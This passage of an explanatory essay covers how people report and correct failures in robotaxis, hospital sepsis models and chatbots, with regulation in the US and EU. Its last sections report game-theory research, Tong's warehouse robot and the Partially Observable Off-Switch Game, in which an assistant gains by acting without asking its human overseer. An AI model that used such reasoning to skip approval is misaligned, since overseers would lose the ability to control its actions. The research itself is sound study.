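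On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and the company then suspended freeway service in other states. Waymo filed a new recall on 19 November and was still working on the remedy the next day, according to *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times. The DMV will consider lifting the ban once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

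An earlier problem with school buses followed a similar course. Waymo reports in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that it first detected the problem on 22 September 2025, when its field monitoring picked up a car that had slowed for a school bus and then moved off before the bus withdrew its stop arm. Over the next two months the cars also drew 12 traffic citations, which gave Waymo a second source of information from outside the company. Engineers traced the behaviour to an August software release that could make a car treat itself as blocking the bus and move out of its way.

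| Problem | First event in Waymo's account | First response | Software fix in every affected car | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped school buses | 22 September 2025 | Software update from 5 November | 17 November 2025 | NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 because most incidents came after the fix |
| Closed freeway ramps and lanes | 11 April 2026 | Freeway limits after a review began on 20 April | 29 June 2026 | New incidents from October, then a ban and another recall |
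| Flooded faster roads | 20 April 2026 | Limits on the same day | Still in development in May 2026 | Service pauses in Georgia and Texas in May |

Even a successful software fix takes weeks. A road crew with a robotaxi heading towards it needs some way to redirect that car now.

### A police officer's signal

Most directly, a police officer can wave the car to a stop. On 8 May 2026, an officer at a junction did this and a Waymo stopped. Passing traffic then briefly blocked its view of the officer. According to AutoSpies, the junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and hit a vehicle coming out from behind a large obstruction.

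The car had followed the officer's instruction only while the officer was in view. A human driver would normally understand that "stop" still applies when a bus passes in front of the person who gave it. The software let the instruction expire too early, in the sense used for maps and memory stores. It should have kept the instruction until the officer gave another one, or until it had good evidence that the officer had stopped directing traffic.

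Waymo began sending out a correction in mid-September and finished on 6 November, almost six months after the crash. It announced the recall later that month. The correction should help when an officer is standing at the junction, but most road hazards have no officer nearby.

### How remote assistance works

A person in an office can also help a driverless car. In remote driving, that person steers the car over a network connection. In remote assistance, the person gives information or advice while the car's software keeps driving. Waymo describes its system as remote assistance.

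Suppose a car comes to a street with cones across one lane and a lorry stopped in the other. The software can't determine with enough confidence whether the street is closed, so it slows or stops the car and sends a question to the remote staff. A staff member sees live pictures from the car's cameras and a computer-drawn view of the objects the car has detected, and might answer that the street is open or suggest a path around the lorry.

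The software treats this reply as one more piece of information. The car can follow the suggested path if it is clear, but the software should reject the path or wait if a cyclist appears there. The person helps the car interpret the scene, while the software decides when to move, how to steer and when to brake.

This division makes sense because the video reaches the office with a delay, and the connection can fail. A person can answer "Is this street closed?" slightly late with little harm, but braking that late could cause a crash.

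The process usually begins when the car's software is uncertain and requests help. Nothing triggers a request if the software fails to recognise a construction zone, or if it detects deep water but has a rule that allows it to continue. In both cases someone else has to report the problem, and a passenger is often the best placed to do it.

A passenger's report is also much easier to check than an anonymous report on a map, because the company knows which car the passenger is in and can look through its cameras. The passenger wouldn't need to be able to steer the car, as long as a message such as "we're driving through roadworks" brought a staff member to the video feed at once. Even if nine out of ten such messages were false alarms, staff would need only a short look to dismiss each one.

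Waymo's June remedy was a partial step in this direction. The company told NHTSA that it had enabled more remote assistance for cars entering a freeway construction zone, but it didn't specify what the remote staff could now do or whether a passenger could summon them. This measure and the new software together were not enough to prevent the incidents in October and November.

### When many cars ask at once

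In December 2025, a power cut left nearly 130,000 San Franciscans without electricity. CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations* reported that traffic signals went dark across about a third of the city and that robotaxis stopped in intersections and blocked major streets. Waymo later explained that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from staff, and that a surge of these requests had caused delays.

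A small calculation shows why a surge can stop so many cars. Suppose 500 cars share 40 remote staff and each answer takes 30 seconds. The staff can then answer 80 questions a minute. On an ordinary day, each car sends about one question an hour, or roughly eight a minute for all 500, so hardly any car has to wait.

During a power cut, suppose each car drives for three minutes after an answer before it reaches another dark signal and asks again. With 80 answers a minute, the staff can keep only 80 × 3 = 240 cars moving. The other 260 are standing still at any given moment, and an average stop lasts 260/80 minutes, or about three and a quarter, instead of 30 seconds. (Waymo's real figures may be very different.)

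Doubling the staff would cut the number of stopped cars to about 70 in this example, but most of the extra people would have nothing to do on a normal day. A cheaper remedy is for the company to confirm that the power is out in a district, then tell every car there to treat dark signals as four-way stops without asking. One verified report would then replace most of the hundreds of identical questions. Waymo said after the power cut that it was updating its cars to recognise outages better, which should have a similar effect.

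The city also had trouble giving Waymo information. Officials could not reach the company that night until Mayor Daniel Lurie phoned personally, according to CBS News' *San Francisco cracks down on where robotaxis can go during Fleet Week*. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo project manager Sam Cooper took full responsibility for the "communication gaps" and acknowledged that the city's emergency department and other agencies had struggled to reach the company.

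A mayor's phone call is a poor feedback channel for a city with hundreds of robotaxis because it depends on one person being awake and having the right number.

### Two minutes to redirect a fleet

California adopted new rules for driverless vehicles on 28 April 2026, and their emergency provisions took effect on 1 July. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must give first responders, such as firefighters and police, a two-way communication link and respond to their calls within 30 seconds. If this rule had been in force and working in December, officials would not have needed the mayor's help to get through.

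The rules also let local emergency officials close an area to driverless vehicles by sending an electronic order. This is called geofencing because the order sets a boundary on a map. Within two minutes of receiving the order, a company must direct its cars to leave the area or stay out of it until the incident is over. If cars break the restriction, the DMV can limit or suspend the company's permit.

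The two-minute limit applies to the company's message to its cars. A car in heavy traffic may need much longer to leave, and a stalled car may not be able to leave.

An order to avoid an area works even when a car's sensors are wrong, because it is an instruction rather than a report of road conditions. The car will stay off a road inside the boundary even if the road looks clear. However, the order has to cover the right streets, and someone has to remember to lift it.

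### Who can send an order?

The company needs to know that a message is genuine because one message can redirect a whole fleet. The DMV's announcement lets only local emergency officials send these messages but doesn't explain how a company should confirm a sender's identity.

One reasonable method would be for each city to register its emergency centre in advance and attach a digital signature to every order. The company's software could check the signature almost instantly. A valid signature would show that the sender had the city's secret key, but the key could have been stolen, or the official could have drawn the boundary incorrectly.

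The company could also phone the emergency centre to check the order, but two minutes leaves little time for a call, and the centre may be overwhelmed during a real disaster. If the order covers a small area, the company should therefore obey first and phone afterwards. The earlier rule for acting on uncertain reports supports this even if the order is somewhat doubtful, because obeying a false order delays some passengers, while ignoring a real one could hold up an ambulance.

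A mistaken order for half a city would do much more harm. Passengers could end up far from their destinations, including some who can't walk the rest of the way. Cars leaving at the same time could also jam the streets along the boundary, which might obstruct the emergency vehicles the rule is supposed to help. An automatic warning before the official sends an unusually large order would catch some of these errors without using any of the company's two minutes.

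Ordinary residents can't issue geofencing orders. They can report a closure to a navigation app, but the app can wait for other drivers to confirm it before rerouting everyone. A geofencing order has no such check, so if residents could issue one, a single person who disliked robotaxis could keep them off the street. A city can also discipline or retrain an official who misuses the power, but it may not be able to identify an anonymous caller.

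Residents can still redirect cars indirectly. Someone who sees a fallen power line can call the emergency services, and an official can then order cars to avoid the area. This adds a useful check, but the two-minute limit starts only when the company receives the order, so it excludes the time a dispatcher spends answering the call, judging it and drawing a boundary.

Emergency calls are also badly suited to reporting smaller hazards. A dip that is beginning to fill with water may not seem urgent enough to call about, although it could trap the next robotaxi. A company could handle such reports by having remote staff look through the cameras of the nearest car. If they saw deep water, they could close that road to the fleet. A false report would take a minute of somebody's time and wouldn't divert any passengers.

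### What has happened since July?

Three days after the emergency provisions took effect, more than 100,000 people crowded San Francisco's waterfront for the Fourth of July fireworks. The city had arranged a geofence in advance to manage traffic, but several robotaxis stalled in traffic lanes, and some reportedly ran out of battery power. City officials and transport campaigners said that tow trucks got caught in the congestion and that removing some of the cars took three to four hours.

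A geofence is of little use against this kind of failure, because a car with a flat battery can't leave when ordered to, and cars that stay outside the boundary can still block the streets around it. In mid-July, Lurie asked the state to require companies to keep disabled cars out of traffic lanes, adapt routes in real time during emergencies, and share live operating data with cities. He also wanted companies to show through testing that their cars could handle large public events.

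ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026) reported on 11 July that first responders were still raising concerns about driverless cars blocking emergency routes. Maxwell's *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies* (2026) reported that Kevin Mullin, a congressman from San Mateo, introduced a federal bill later that month to standardise what companies must do when their vehicles meet emergency crews.

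The incident on Interstate 280 in November shows another limit of geofencing. The Highway Patrol was conducting a traffic break, in which patrol vehicles slow or hold back the traffic behind them. A fixed boundary on a map is poorly suited to a traffic break because the restriction moves with the patrol vehicles. The robotaxi needed to recognise what the officers in front of it were doing.

The clearest use of geofencing since July was for Fleet Week in October, when San Francisco kept robotaxis out of parts of its northern waterfront from 10 a.m. to 6 p.m. for three days. Ordinary taxis, Uber and Lyft could still operate there. The city's transport agency wanted to reduce congestion and protect pedestrians, and it announced the boundaries beforehand. Neither this restriction nor the one on the Fourth of July shows whether an official can reach Waymo during an unexpected emergency and get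 its cars out of the way in time.

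## Who must report that a model no longer fits its conditions, and who must act?

A California emergency official can order robotaxis out of an area, but a nurse who thinks a hospital's model no longer fits its patients has no such power. She can tell her managers, but in the United States the hospital's own rules mostly determine what happens next. The law requires a hospital to report only after a death or a serious injury.

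### The sepsis alert that Michigan switched off

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. To catch it early, many US hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model, made by the records-software company Epic Systems. The model scores each patient's risk and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold. Nurses at the University of Michigan's hospital reported that there were too many alerts, and the hospital stopped them in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first Covid-19 patient.

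Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) described the case in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter to the New England Journal of Medicine. They wrote that the alerts were spurious because the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. A fever that once suggested a bacterial infection could now easily mean Covid-19. This is concept shift, because the same temperature chart now has a different correct interpretation. The hospital's committee for clinical AI, chaired by a co-author of the letter, decided to stop using the model.

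Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's. The share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% (953 of 10,159) three weeks before the first Covid-19 case to 21% (1,363 of 6,634) three weeks after it. Alerts increased by 43% even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Two weeks later the share had reached 23%.

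Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the patients who remained were sicker on average. If only patients who never set off an alert had left, and nothing else had changed, the same 953 alerts would have come from 14% of the remaining patients. That accounts for a little under half of the rise from 9% to 21%, and the additional 410 alerts a day account for the rest.

Wong and colleagues did not check whether the alerts were right. More than a quarter of hospitalised Covid-19 patients in the first wave died or needed intensive care, so many alerts may have correctly identified people in danger. The study supports the nurses' complaint that alerts had increased, but it can't confirm the letter's claim that they were spurious. The study and the letter aren't fully independent, because Karandeep Singh of the University of Michigan co-wrote both.

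The hospital could act without settling this. Even a correct alert may be unhelpful if it starts a routine designed for bacterial sepsis in a patient with a virus, or if the nurses have no time to answer it. "Too many alerts" is a rating of the model's output. It gave the committee a reason to pause the alerts, which the committee could later restore, but retraining the model would have required a report of what had changed about the patients.

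The share of patients who set off alerts generally rose in larger hospitals but followed no common pattern in smaller ones, so telling every hospital to switch off the model might have been wrong for some of them.

### What clinicians and monitoring programs each miss

A monitoring program compares a model's inputs, outputs or accuracy with earlier figures. It can show that something has changed, but often not why.

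*Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"*, by Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, describes a study of laboratory tests. For up to 86% of the tests, the time a doctor ordered the test mattered more to a predictive model than the result did. A plausible reason is that a doctor who orders an unusual test in the middle of the night is worried about the patient. If the hospital later adds that test to a standard set for everyone it admits, the model may start to rate healthy patients as high-risk. A monitoring program would detect more tests and higher scores, but the doctors who designed the new set would know the cause and could warn the committee before the hospital started using it.

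The letter asks clinicians to flag changes such as new documentation templates, new treatments, or patients who differ from the ward's usual patients. These reports describe changed conditions, so a clinician can make them before the model has made any mistake.

Measuring a model's accuracy also requires correct answers to compare its predictions with, and hospitals can change how they record those answers. After the US Medicare agency introduced new sepsis codes and payment groups, recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately, while recorded deaths in this group fell. A program that compared a model's predictions with billing codes might have reported that the model had begun to miss most cases, even though a doctor on the ward would have seen much the same patients as the week before.

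Other changes are not visible to clinicians treating patients. A model that predicted deaths in intensive care suddenly got worse when the data software changed from CareVue to MetaVision, which recorded identical measurements slightly differently. Researchers restored its performance by adjusting the inputs. Similarly, when insurance records for more than 18 million US adults moved from one international system of diagnosis codes to the next, one in six diagnostic categories immediately became more or less common by over 20%. A count by category would reveal these shifts, but no doctor sees enough patients to notice them.

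Clinicians also have trouble noticing cases that the model misses. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, cites an outside test of the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays. The model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were right. It raised no alert for 83% of patients without sepsis. These figures imply that about 66 of every 1,000 hospital stays would involve sepsis. The model would catch 22 of those cases, miss 44 and raise about 159 false alarms.

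Each false alarm interrupts someone, but nothing appears on the screen when the model misses a case. Staff may still diagnose the patient without ever connecting the case to the model. Hundreds of hospitals used this model before anyone tested it independently.

Ward staff who complain will therefore tend to want fewer alerts. If a committee responded by raising the alert threshold, it would receive fewer complaints, but the model would miss more cases of sepsis. To judge the change, somebody has to look at patients who did not set off an alert.

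### How many hospitals check?

Finlayson and colleagues want hospitals to make reporting easy and to tell clinicians who report a concern that the committee has noted it and what the committee has done. They also suggest running a model silently in a new setting first, so the committee can examine its predictions before they affect patients' care.

Many hospitals still do little to check their models. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* found that in 2024, 58.1% of hospitals using machine learning evaluated and monitored models after introducing them. The share that checked the accuracy of all or most models rose from 62.6% in 2023 to 70.7% in 2024, and the share that checked for bias rose from 45% to 56.9%. Hospitals reported these figures themselves, and the figures don't show how often a clinician's concern led anyone to change a model.

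Rural hospitals and small "critical access" hospitals evaluate their models less often than wealthier ones, according to *Moving beyond the benchmarks*. A small hospital also has fewer sepsis cases to estimate accuracy from, so it probably has to rely more on staff reports and on the vendor. In comments reported by the trade magazine 24x7, the American Hospital Association asked the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to focus on higher-risk devices and deal with hospitals' lack of infrastructure and resources.

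### Reporting to the FDA

The FDA's reporting rules apply only to software that counts as a medical device. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), whether a clinical tool counts depends partly on whether it supports or replaces a professional's judgment, and whether the professional can review the basis for its advice.

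Under FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*, a hospital must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. It doesn't have to report a malfunction that has hurt nobody, even one that would probably kill someone if it happened again. Staff can report such a malfunction voluntarily through MedWatch, the agency's safety reporting program. So a hospital would not have to report a flood of alerts like the one in Michigan, which caused no known injury.

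A complaint to the manufacturer has more legal effect. The FDA defines a complaint as any written, electronic or spoken claim that a device on the market is deficient in, for example, its reliability or performance. A nurse's email would probably qualify. The manufacturer has to keep every complaint on file, evaluate it, and tell the FDA if it reveals a malfunction likely to cause death or serious injury. But as in the Paxson case against Google, recording a complaint doesn't mean that anyone will correct the problem.

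A slow decline in a model's performance is especially hard to report. *AEGIS*, an October 2026 paper on governing medical AI, argues that the FDA's database of adverse events can't capture such a decline because it isn't a reportable event. If a model catches 60% of sepsis cases one year and 50% the next, 20 more out of every 200 patients with sepsis go without an alert, but nobody can easily tell which 20 the model would have caught before. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* proposes that the database accept problems beyond traditional adverse events, but this would help only where someone had measured the decline.

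A manufacturer that accepts a clinician's report may still need regulatory clearance before it can change the model. According to *AEGIS*, more than 1,500 devices using machine learning had FDA authorisation by June 2026, and manufacturers generally lock their models before sale. Changing a model may require a new submission to the FDA, unless the change is covered by a predetermined change control plan. In this plan, the manufacturer describes future changes and sets performance requirements for them. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission. Such a plan could allow a company to recalibrate a sepsis model for new patients, but it doesn't require the company to do so.

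### What the FDA has said since 2025

The FDA published draft guidance on AI devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, in January 2025, marked "Not for implementation". The draft advises manufacturers to have a plan for monitoring performance after sale, according to *From Bench to Bedside*, an article on AI law in health care. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported on 2 October that the agency had still not finished the guidance but had made it a priority for the next 12 months.

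FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (September 2025) asks how to measure AI performance in real use. It observes that companies mostly evaluate these devices with past data or fixed benchmarks, which aren't designed to predict behaviour in changing conditions. It also asks what should trigger a closer evaluation, how to balance expert review with automatic monitoring, and how best to use feedback in model updates. These are the right questions, but the request explicitly proposes no new policy.

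A discussion paper from August 2026 covers devices based on generative AI, which includes language models. According to Arnold & Porter, it suggests that manufacturers could monitor devices after sale by periodically repeating benchmark tests, watching for declining performance, and having clinicians review samples of a device's output. If the samples included patients for whom the device raised no concern, the review could also reveal cases the device missed.

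In a paper that creates no duties, the FDA asks how manufacturers, clinicians and hospitals should divide this work, and how a manufacturer should detect that another company has changed the underlying language model. It also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz (2026) notes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the agency has suggested this exchange before but, in her experience, has been reluctant to make it. The monitoring ideas may also require new legal powers. The FDA's paper had received more than 500 comments by the time RAPS published *GenAI*.

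### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act gives duties to both providers and deployers of high-risk systems, such as those that triage emergency patients. Under Article 26, the deployer must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and inform the provider where relevant. A deployer that has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, even when staff use it as instructed, must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities without undue delay.

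The duty falls on the hospital as an organisation. The hospital can hardly meet it if nurses have no way to tell the responsible staff what they have noticed.

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's life, including data from deployers, rather than wait for complaints. If the data give the provider reason to think that the system no longer meets the Act's requirements, the provider must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it under Article 20. One of those requirements is an appropriate level of accuracy. The Act sets no general figure for this, so a provider and a hospital could easily disagree about when a decline requires a fix.

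Article 73 covers serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must report them to the authorities, investigate and take corrective action. If the AI is itself a medical device, most such reports go through the existing rules for devices instead.

None of this binds hospitals yet. Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties, as The National Law Review reported that month. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

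| Who | What triggers the duty | What they must do | Does it require a fix? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US hospital | A death that a device may have caused | Tell the FDA and the manufacturer within 10 working days | No |
| US hospital | A serious injury that a device may have caused | Tell the manufacturer within 10 working days | No |
| US manufacturer | A death, a serious injury or a dangerous malfunction | Tell the FDA within 30 days, or 5 working days if the event needs urgent remedial action | Not under the reporting rule |
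| US manufacturer | Any complaint about performance | Record and evaluate it | No |
| EU deployer | Reason to think that the system poses a risk | Tell the provider and the authorities, and suspend use | No, but use must stop |
| EU provider | A serious incident | Report it within 15 days, 10 for a death, or 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Yes |
| EU provider | Reason to think that the system breaks the Act's requirements | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall it immediately | Yes, or the system must go |

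### When the outdated fact is about a person

Article 5 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data about themselves corrected. The organisation normally has a month to respond, or up to three months for complex requests.

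These rules were easy enough to apply to a customer database, but a wrong date of birth is much harder to correct in a language model's weights.

In April 2024 noyb, a privacy group in Vienna, complained to Austria's data protection authority about ChatGPT, which kept giving a wrong date of birth for a public figure. The person had asked OpenAI to correct or erase the date. According to noyb, OpenAI refused, saying that it could not correct the date and could block it only by blocking everything about the person.

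OpenAI's position seems too narrow. A company could put a verified correction in a memory store. This won't work every time, but the GDPR requires reasonable steps. A better reason for caution is that people may lie about themselves. A politician could ask a company to "correct" a true report of a criminal conviction, so the company needs evidence before it changes the model's answer.

In March 2025 noyb brought a second complaint, this time in Norway. Arve Hjalmar Holmen had asked ChatGPT who he was. It falsely replied that he had murdered two of his sons and received a 21-year sentence, but it gave his real home town and the correct number of children. By the time of the complaint, ChatGPT could search the web and no longer told the story. OpenAI told reporters that the complaint concerned an older version, which it had since improved with search. noyb considered the change insufficient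 because the false information might still be in the model.

Regulators have disagreed about what a model contains. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that language models don't store personal data, so people's rights apply to a system's inputs and outputs. That December, the European Data Protection Board concluded that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous and that authorities must judge each case. On Hamburg's view, search or a stored correction could fully remedy a false statement. If the model itself contains the statement, a person may also be entitled to have the weights changed.

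Neither complaint had led to a decision by March 2025. Ireland's regulator said then that it was still handling the Austrian complaint, which it had received in September 2024.

In April 2023, Italy's regulator proposed a practical compromise in its conditions for lifting its temporary ban on ChatGPT. OpenAI had to let people ask it to correct false statements about them, or to erase the statements if correction was technically impossible. Erasure is a good remedy for a false murder accusation, but a poor one when a doctor has moved and the chatbot still names her old clinic, because patients who ask where to find her would then get no answer.

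## What can user reports not reveal?

A right to have a mistake corrected helps only if somebody notices the mistake. When an operator receives no reports about a road, the map may be right, or it may be wrong and nobody has reported it.

### The arithmetic of silence

In the earlier example, a driver who passes a closed road reports it with probability 0.05. If drivers decide independently, the probability that n of them pass without a single report is

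0.95^n

For ten drivers, this is about 60%. For 200, it is about 1 in 29,000.

An app that relies on drivers' reports stays wrong longest on quiet roads. On average, the 20th driver to pass is the first to report. That driver passes after six minutes on a road with 200 cars an hour, but after two days on a lane with ten cars a day. If the app waits for a second report, the correction takes four days on the lane, and the first report may have expired by then.

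On both roads, an average of 19 drivers reach the barrier before anyone reports it, so an operator who counts only misled drivers will think the two roads are mapped equally well. But the map of the lane is wrong for two days, and an ambulance may need to use the lane before the map is corrected.

Silence is also weaker evidence on the lane. If one road in 1,000 is closed, ten drivers who report nothing lower the probability of a closure only to about 0.6 in 1,000, by the same Bayesian update used for reports. Two hundred such drivers almost rule out a closure.

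### Unequal reporting

People in some places are also more likely to report what they see. Suppose 30 trees fall in one neighbourhood and residents report all of them, while 90 fall in another and residents report a third. The city's records would show 30 fallen trees in each.

Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, used repeated reports of the same incident to get around this problem. Their model assumes that once a tree has fallen, reports arrive at random at a constant average rate, λ, until the city deals with it. The average wait for the first report is then 1/λ. Nobody knows when the tree fell, so nobody can measure that wait directly. But the first report shows that the tree is down, and later reports should keep arriving at the same rate. The estimate is therefore

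λ = further reports / days of observation

with both totals taken over all the reported incidents. Suppose that ten reported trees each lie there for three days after the first report, which makes 30 days of observation. If 15 further reports arrive, λ is 0.5 a day and the average wait for a first report is two days. If only five arrive, the wait is six days. Neither calculation needs the number of trees that nobody reported.

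The researchers stopped counting reports about a tree when the city inspected or worked on it, or after a fixed period. They couldn't stop just before the second report, because the count would then always be zero. They also removed repeat reports from the same caller.

The method was applied to requests that New Yorkers made about street trees between June 2017 and June 2020. The table gives the estimated average wait before the first report for a tree of average size.

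| Problem | Manhattan | Queens |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard from a tree in poor condition | 2.2 days | 4.3 days |
| Illegal damage to a tree in poor condition | 15.9 days | 30.7 days |
| Root, sewer or pavement problem | 111.3 days | 221.2 days |

Residents of downtown Manhattan reported similar incidents at about three times the rate of residents of Queens. Reporting was faster in areas with higher population density, higher incomes, more college graduates and a larger share of white residents. Chicago also had large differences between neighbourhoods, but some of these characteristics had a different relationship with reporting there, so the New York pattern may not apply to other cities.

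Slow reporting accounted for only part of the delay. The city resolved the most dangerous tree problems within two days in Manhattan and 14 days in Queens. In the Bronx, residents reported quickly but the city responded slowly, so encouraging them to report more would have helped little.

The method assumes that people report independently, which is reasonable for a fallen tree in a public street. It would work less well on a navigation app that shows the first report to everyone, since later drivers may see that report and not bother to send their own. Waze's delay in showing closures to other drivers would reduce this problem.

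*Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* (Balachandar, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) compares 9.6 million New York reports with about a million inspections covering streets, parks, rats, food sellers and other businesses. It leaves out inspections prompted by residents' reports, because those would mostly be in places where people complain.

A model trained only on reports predicted inspectors' findings poorly, with a correlation of 0.10, compared with 0.53 for a model trained on both reports and inspections. But the reports-only model was much better at predicting future reports (0.54 against 0.24). It had learned where people complain, which was a poor guide to where conditions were bad. A company that checks its map only against new reports could therefore wrongly conclude that the map is improving.

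New York's parks department is considering more inspections in areas where people report less. It may also rank incidents by when they probably began instead of when someone first reported them, so that a neighbourhood doesn't lose priority because a report came late.

### Errors that users don't notice

Some changes are too gradual for anyone to report. Suppose an app correctly estimates that a commute takes 20 minutes, and traffic then adds 12 seconds to the journey each month. After two years, the estimate is nearly five minutes too short. But journey times vary by several minutes from day to day, so no driver notices an extra 12 seconds, and the estimate doesn't become wrong on any particular day.

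The operator could easily detect a 12-second rise in the average journey time from its own records. If individual journey times have a standard deviation of four minutes, the average of 10,000 independent journeys varies by only about 2.4 seconds through chance. Hospital monitoring programs have the same advantage over clinicians.

Other errors look plausible, and someone who asks a chatbot for a clinic's address usually doesn't know it already. A patient sent to an empty building finds out, but many errors are never discovered this way. Suppose the clinic has extended its closing time from 4 p.m. to 6 p.m. and the chatbot still gives the old one. A patient who arrives at 3 finds the clinic open, and one who can't get there before 5 stays at home, so neither discovers the mistake.

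A system can also harm people who don't use it. If a shortcut through a village saves 500 drivers three minutes each, the drivers will rate the route highly, but villagers who can no longer cross the road can't rate it because they didn't drive it. The residents of Tulliemet were in this position during the false closure of the A9. If a hospital's model wrongly scores a patient as low-risk, the patient may not know that the hospital uses a model. A feedback channel inside the product will miss most of these people, so the operator also needs one that anyone can use.

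### When users stop checking

A system can receive fewer complaints because it has improved or because its users have come to trust it. If a chatbot gets 2% of its answers wrong and users check one answer in five, they will find about 40 errors in every 10,000 answers. If a better version gets 1% wrong but users check only one answer in 50, they will find two. Complaints would fall by 95%, but errors would fall by only half.

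To measure the real improvement, the company has to check answers that nobody complained about. If it checks 300 at random and finds no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1%, because a system with a 1% error rate would pass this check only about 5% of the time (0.99^300).

A user's trust can also make a warning useless. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, gives the example of a warehouse robot that is about to take an item from a high shelf. The robot's sensors have detected a partly collapsed bracket that the supervisor can't see from the floor. She thinks there is a 30% chance of danger. A safe grasp is worth 430 and a dangerous one costs 840, so her expected payoff is

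0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49

She would therefore let the robot continue if it asked her. Asking would lower the payoff by 100 without changing her decision, so a robot that chooses the action with the higher expected payoff goes ahead with the grasp without asking.

If the supervisor instead understands that the robot asks only when it has detected a hazard, she can infer from the question that she should stop the robot. Over repeated tasks, she might also learn this from accidents or the robot's earlier questions. The example is theoretical, and Tong doesn't measure how often real supervisors trust a system too much.

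### When an assistant should not wait

The warehouse robot would have done better to ask a supervisor who understood the question, but an assistant can sometimes do better by not asking, even if it shares the human's goal exactly. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) showed this with a simple mathematical game.

The human and the assistant receive the same payoff, but each observes only part of the situation. The assistant can act immediately, switch itself off, or wait for the human to decide whether to let it act or switch it off. In the original 2017 Off-Switch Game, the human knew her own preferences and everything the assistant knew, so the assistant never lost anything by waiting.

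In one example, the human wants to delete some files and knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant doesn't know this, but it knows whether the deletion code was written for version 1.0 or 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| Operating system | Payoff from legacy code | Payoff from modern code |
|---|---|---|
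| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always waits. On version 1.0, the human expects an average payoff of (3 − 5)/2 = −1, so she switches the assistant off. On version 2.0, she expects (−1 + 5)/2 = 2 and lets it act. The average payoff over the four combinations is

(0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1

The assistant does better if it runs legacy code immediately and waits only when the code is modern. The average is then

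(3 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4

On version 1.0, the human's refusal is sensible given what she knows, but it blocks legacy code that would have worked. The assistant avoids this by acting without her approval. The drawback is that it sometimes runs legacy code on version 2.0, which she would have allowed anyway.

A report would work better than either policy. If the human first says "I'm on version 1.0", the assistant can run the code only when it is compatible, and the average payoff rises to (3 + 5)/4 = 2. The report tells the assistant which version she has, whereas switching it off conveys only her decision. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if either player can tell the other everything they have observed, the better-informed player can make the decision without any loss.

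### Why better information can reduce deference

An assistant should not always defer more to a human who knows more, as a second version of the example shows. This version has three operating systems and two kinds of code, again with every combination equally likely.

| Operating system | Payoff from code A | Payoff from code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

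If the human sees only the first digit of the version number, the assistant should always wait. She switches the assistant off when the version is 1.0 or 1.1, which she can't tell apart, and lets it act when the version is 2.0. The average payoff is 1.

If the human sees the full version number, the assistant should run code A immediately and wait only with code B, which gives an average of 4/3. When she couldn't see the full number, waiting with code A prevented the loss of 2 on version 1.1. But if she knows she is on version 1.1, she would let the assistant act, because she can't see which code it has and B's possible gain of 3 outweighs A's possible loss of 2. Waiting with code A would then prevent only the gain of 1 on version 1.0.

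Garber and colleagues also found cases in which an assistant defers less after losing information or gaining a limited way to send messages. Extra information never lowers the average payoff if the human and the assistant both use the best possible strategies, but it can if the human ignores what the assistant's decision to wait reveals about the assistant's information.

These results assume that the game lasts one round, the human is rational, both players know the rules and share a payoff, and asking doesn't reduce that payoff. Garber and colleagues warn that a payoff may not capture everything the human wants, and they don't know how often such cases arise in practice.

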